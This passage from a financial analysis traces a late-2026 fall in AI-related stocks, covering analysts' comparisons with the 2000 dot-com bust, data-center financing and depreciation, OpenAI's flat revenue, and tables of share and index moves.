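Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, was more cautious than Baker about the present and less reassured by good results. Clients kept asking him whether AI shares were crashing, and in a note of 18 November, which JRJ's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026) summarizes, he answered that it was too early to conclude that. Hyperscalers had not cut their plans, the price of renting AI processors suggested that demand for computing was still strong, and the Federal Reserve had only just started raising rates.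 He added that markets usually fall and recover several times before a real crash.

He then pointed out that investors could have said nearly all of this in the summer of 2000, after the Nasdaq's first big rebound. People who had bought on earlier dips had done well. The internet was revolutionary, and the big technology companies were making good money. Investors were moving from unprofitable startups to the safety of Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft.

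Cisco's profits were real, but its customers included internet startups and young telecom companies that paid for equipment with money from share sales, venture capital and risky bonds. When investors stopped supplying that money, these customers stopped ordering. Cisco still reported strong sales for a while because it was filling a backlog of orders placed when funding was easy to get. Within six months, a shortage of equipment had turned into a glut.

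This is the strongest answer to Bordoloi's case from sales and backlogs. A shortage can add to a later glut, because buyers who fear missing out order early and order extra, and suppliers build factories to meet those orders. Sales are also among the last figures to fall, which is why Nvidia could double its revenue in the quarter before its shares halved.

The more today's buyers resemble Cisco's, the better the comparison fits. Alphabet and Microsoft have enormous profits, which the telecom startups never had, but the AI developers are a closer match. In an earlier note, dated 22 October, Perkins wrote that about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from 1 percent of their customers, mostly loss-making AI startups funded by venture capital. According to *AI崩盘终极推演* (董静, 2026), the same note forecast that the AI spending boom would end in early 2028, with the S&P 500 falling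 30 percent and technology shares 40 percent.

The October note lists several things that could end it, any one of which would be enough. To earn a reasonable return, the industry needs yearly revenue of $2.5–3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times what it had, which means growing by some 93 percent a year for four years. AI companies would probably issue about $700 billion of bonds in 2027, so each extra percentage point of interest would cost them $7 billion a year on those bonds.

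Some of the debt is hard to see. Meta sold 80 percent of a $30 billion data center project in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion against Meta's promise to rent the site for 20 years. Because Meta split the lease into five four-year terms, only a small part of the obligation appears on its balance sheet. Perkins estimated such hidden liabilities across the industry at $1.5–2 trillion.

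Accounting rules also delay the effect of data center spending on profits. A company doesn't charge depreciation on a data center until it opens. If $10 billion of equipment lasts five years, the charge is zero during construction and then $2 billion a year. When many sites open at once, profits can worsen quickly even if nothing has gone wrong.

According to Perkins, chipmakers' shares can fall even if spending on chips keeps rising. If customers raise their chip purchases from $100 billion to $200 billion one year and to $220 billion the next, the chipmakers' sales growth drops from 100 percent to 10 percent in a year of record sales. If investors had priced the shares for another doubling, the shares would fall.

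Perkins acknowledged that shares were cheaper than in 2000, with the Nasdaq at about 30 times profits compared with more than 80 then. But if profits fell by 40 percent and prices stayed the same, the Nasdaq's ratio would rise from 30 to 50. He told clients to find out where each company's customers get their money, but did not advise them to sell all their technology shares.

His dates are less reliable than his reasoning, because nobody has a good record of forecasting the quarter in which an investment boom will end. A forecast of early 2028 also leaves more than a year in which prices could rise or fall sharply.

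### Ives and the argument that it was panic

The technology analyst Dan Ives thought selling was "the wrong move". In a note on 20 November he described a "perfect storm" of the election, the backlash against data centers, Huang's departure and a central bank determined to raise rates, all hitting at once. He thought investors were giving too little weight to the idea that AI was about to transform the economy, and that they could now buy the likely winners cheaply.

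Events do sometimes coincide by chance, and prices that fall for temporary reasons tend to recover. One item on his list reversed within three days, when Nvidia's shares soared on Huang's return on 23 November. This suggests that Huang's absence had contributed a good deal to the selling. Even the European Central Bank, whose warning about debt Croucher quoted at length, conceded that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

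But interest rates were still rising, and that was more than a change in sentiment. Ives's list also omits the Alphabet and Amazon results that had started the November fall. As Croucher noted, a structural correction and a passing panic "look alike in real time".

### A recovery of eight trading days

AI shares rose for most of the next two weeks, and some professional investors sold during the rally. BNN Bloomberg's *Market Outlook* (2026) reported on 25 November that the fund manager Dan Niles had sold shares in Nvidia, previously his largest holding.

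On 1 December AMD gained 8.4 percent and the Nasdaq closed at 24,800.05, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Choe noted that morning in *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) that rising interest rates were still holding back many other shares. Luke Lango, a technology newsletter editor, said "sellers are running out of ammunition" and was encouraged that prices were holding up despite bad headlines.

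Three days later Lango called the latest headline "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started".

### OpenAI's revenue stalls

The Wall Street Journal had reported late on Thursday 3 December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and below the target of $60 billion or slightly more. The Journal attributed the shortfall to slowing demand from businesses and consumers, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had also cut its fundraising goal from $30 billion to $20 billion.

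The next morning, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline to file its quarterly accounts. Its finance chief had explained earlier in the week that the company "needed to work through a little bit more of our risks". Nvidia could ask for five more days, and a late filing doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the figures. But with an accounting inquiry already open, few investors wanted to wait to find out.

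| Share | Change on 4 December |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% |
| Nebius | −11.5% |
| Oracle | −9.5% |
| AMD, Broadcom | about −8% |
| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Intel | about −7% |
| Anthropic | +4.1% |

OpenAI's largest suppliers had the most to lose. In 2025, Oracle signed a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI, equal to six years of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years. In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15 percent gain to a 7 percent loss in one session.

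Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* quotes Lango as saying that the figure hurt so much because the case for AI shares assumes exponential growth in demand, and the best-known developer wasn't growing at all. But he suspected that customers were switching developers rather than giving up AI, because Anthropic's revenue was still rising. The rise in Anthropic's shares that day fits this. If he is right, chipmakers should be fine, since Anthropic needs processors too. The falls in AMD and Broadcom shares don't show whether he is right, because both companies have large supply deals with OpenAI.

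Annualized revenue is also a rough measure. OpenAI projects recent use over a full year and adds its subscription sales, so a weak month counts twelve times. Tokens were also getting cheaper all autumn, and if the price falls by a third while customers use 50 percent more, revenue stays flat. That would help chipmakers, at least for a time, but hurt OpenAI. OpenAI told CNBC through a source that the broader trend remained strong. Two flat months are too few to refute that, but they were the first direct sign of weak sales at one of the two leading developers, whose sales are supposed to fund everything else.

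More shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling an hour before the close, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), but the index lost 1.5 percent because technology stocks make up so much of it. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives the closing levels.

| Index | 6 October | 1 December | 4 December | 4 December against 6 October |
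|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,599.79 | 24,800.05 | 24,186.78 | −12.4% |
| S&P 500 | 7,818.95 | 7,404.20 | 7,297.07 | −6.7% |

By market convention, the Nasdaq's fall was a correction, but the fall was too small to count as one for the S&P 500, which had recovered about half of its November loss. The Nasdaq was 6.5 percent lower than on 16 July, the day before MacroBusiness first said the bubble had popped.

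Weak employment figures on the same day eased the pressure from interest rates. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the ten-year bond yield slipped to 5.02 percent. Traders still put the chance of a rate rise the following week at roughly 95 percent, but they now expected two more rises in 2027 instead of three. Lower rates raise the value of AI shares, but weak employment can also signal a recession, which was the missing part of Mackintosh's comparison with 2000.

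### What had changed since July

The worry about the cost of AI returned in a stronger form. Others were new, and one had turned upside down.

| Worry | July | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and cash flow | Free cash flow negative at Alphabet, nearly gone at Meta | Negative at most hyperscalers; debt filling the gap |
| Memory prices | Might fall and hurt memory makers | So high that they hurt sales of computers |
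| Revenue from AI | Token prices falling, sales still growing fast | OpenAI's revenue flat for two months |
| Search advertising | Not a prominent concern | Growth slowing at Alphabet, partly because of AI mode |
| Interest rates | Fear that oil would push them up | Federal Reserve raising them; ten-year yield near 5% |
| Politics | Export controls on AI models; war with Iran | Votes against data centers; inquiry into chips diverted to China |
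| Forced selling | Korean leveraged funds, margin calls | Computer-driven funds |

The best explanations for the July fall concerned memory makers and people who had borrowed to buy their shares, and these are weak evidence of whether AI makes money. Alphabet's advertising and OpenAI's sales are stronger evidence, so the autumn fall supports the case for a burst bubble better than the July one, even though nothing in New York matched the KOSPI's 16 percent loss in two days.

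The second fall hit the hyperscalers more broadly than the first. Microsoft and Oracle had already dropped sharply by mid-July, but Alphabet had lost only 6 percent by then and Amazon 11 percent. In the week of Anthropic's debut, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost 9 percent on average, about as much as the whole Nasdaq. Chipmakers still fared worse, with Nvidia losing more than twice as much.

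One thing had not changed. As late as mid-November, by Perkins's account, no hyperscaler had cut its plans.

### Where MacroBusiness and Sify stood

Llewellyn-Smith, who had vowed in August never to call a bubble top, was soon writing headlines like July's again. MacroBusiness' *AI bubble engulfs all* (2026) appeared on 11 October, as chip shares were falling. Its text, from The Market Ear (TME), described AI as dominating American share returns, profit growth and investment while most shares struggled. The bubble in the headline was much larger than the one "in the chips" that he had described in July.

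Two weeks later he asked in a headline whether the AI crash was over. He introduced MacroBusiness' *AI goodbye!* (2026), published on 16 November, as "TME with the doom". TME reported that the Nasdaq 100 had failed to climb back above its average price over the previous 200 days and that funds which trade by rule were selling billions of dollars of shares. It also saw reasons to expect a rebound, since chip stocks were already priced for a disaster in profits and pessimism was close to an extreme. As in July, the headline was gloomier than the text, but this time it was well timed. The worst week since 2020 had just begun, and the rebound that TME thought possible followed a week later.

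The second fall was consistent with the "massive correction" that Bordoloi had expected in his July column for Sify. He distinguished a correction from a collapse by whether the underlying assets kept some value, and in mid-November customers were still paying good prices to rent AI processors. By that test the fall was a correction, even though people who bought Oracle at its peak had lost two-thirds of their money.
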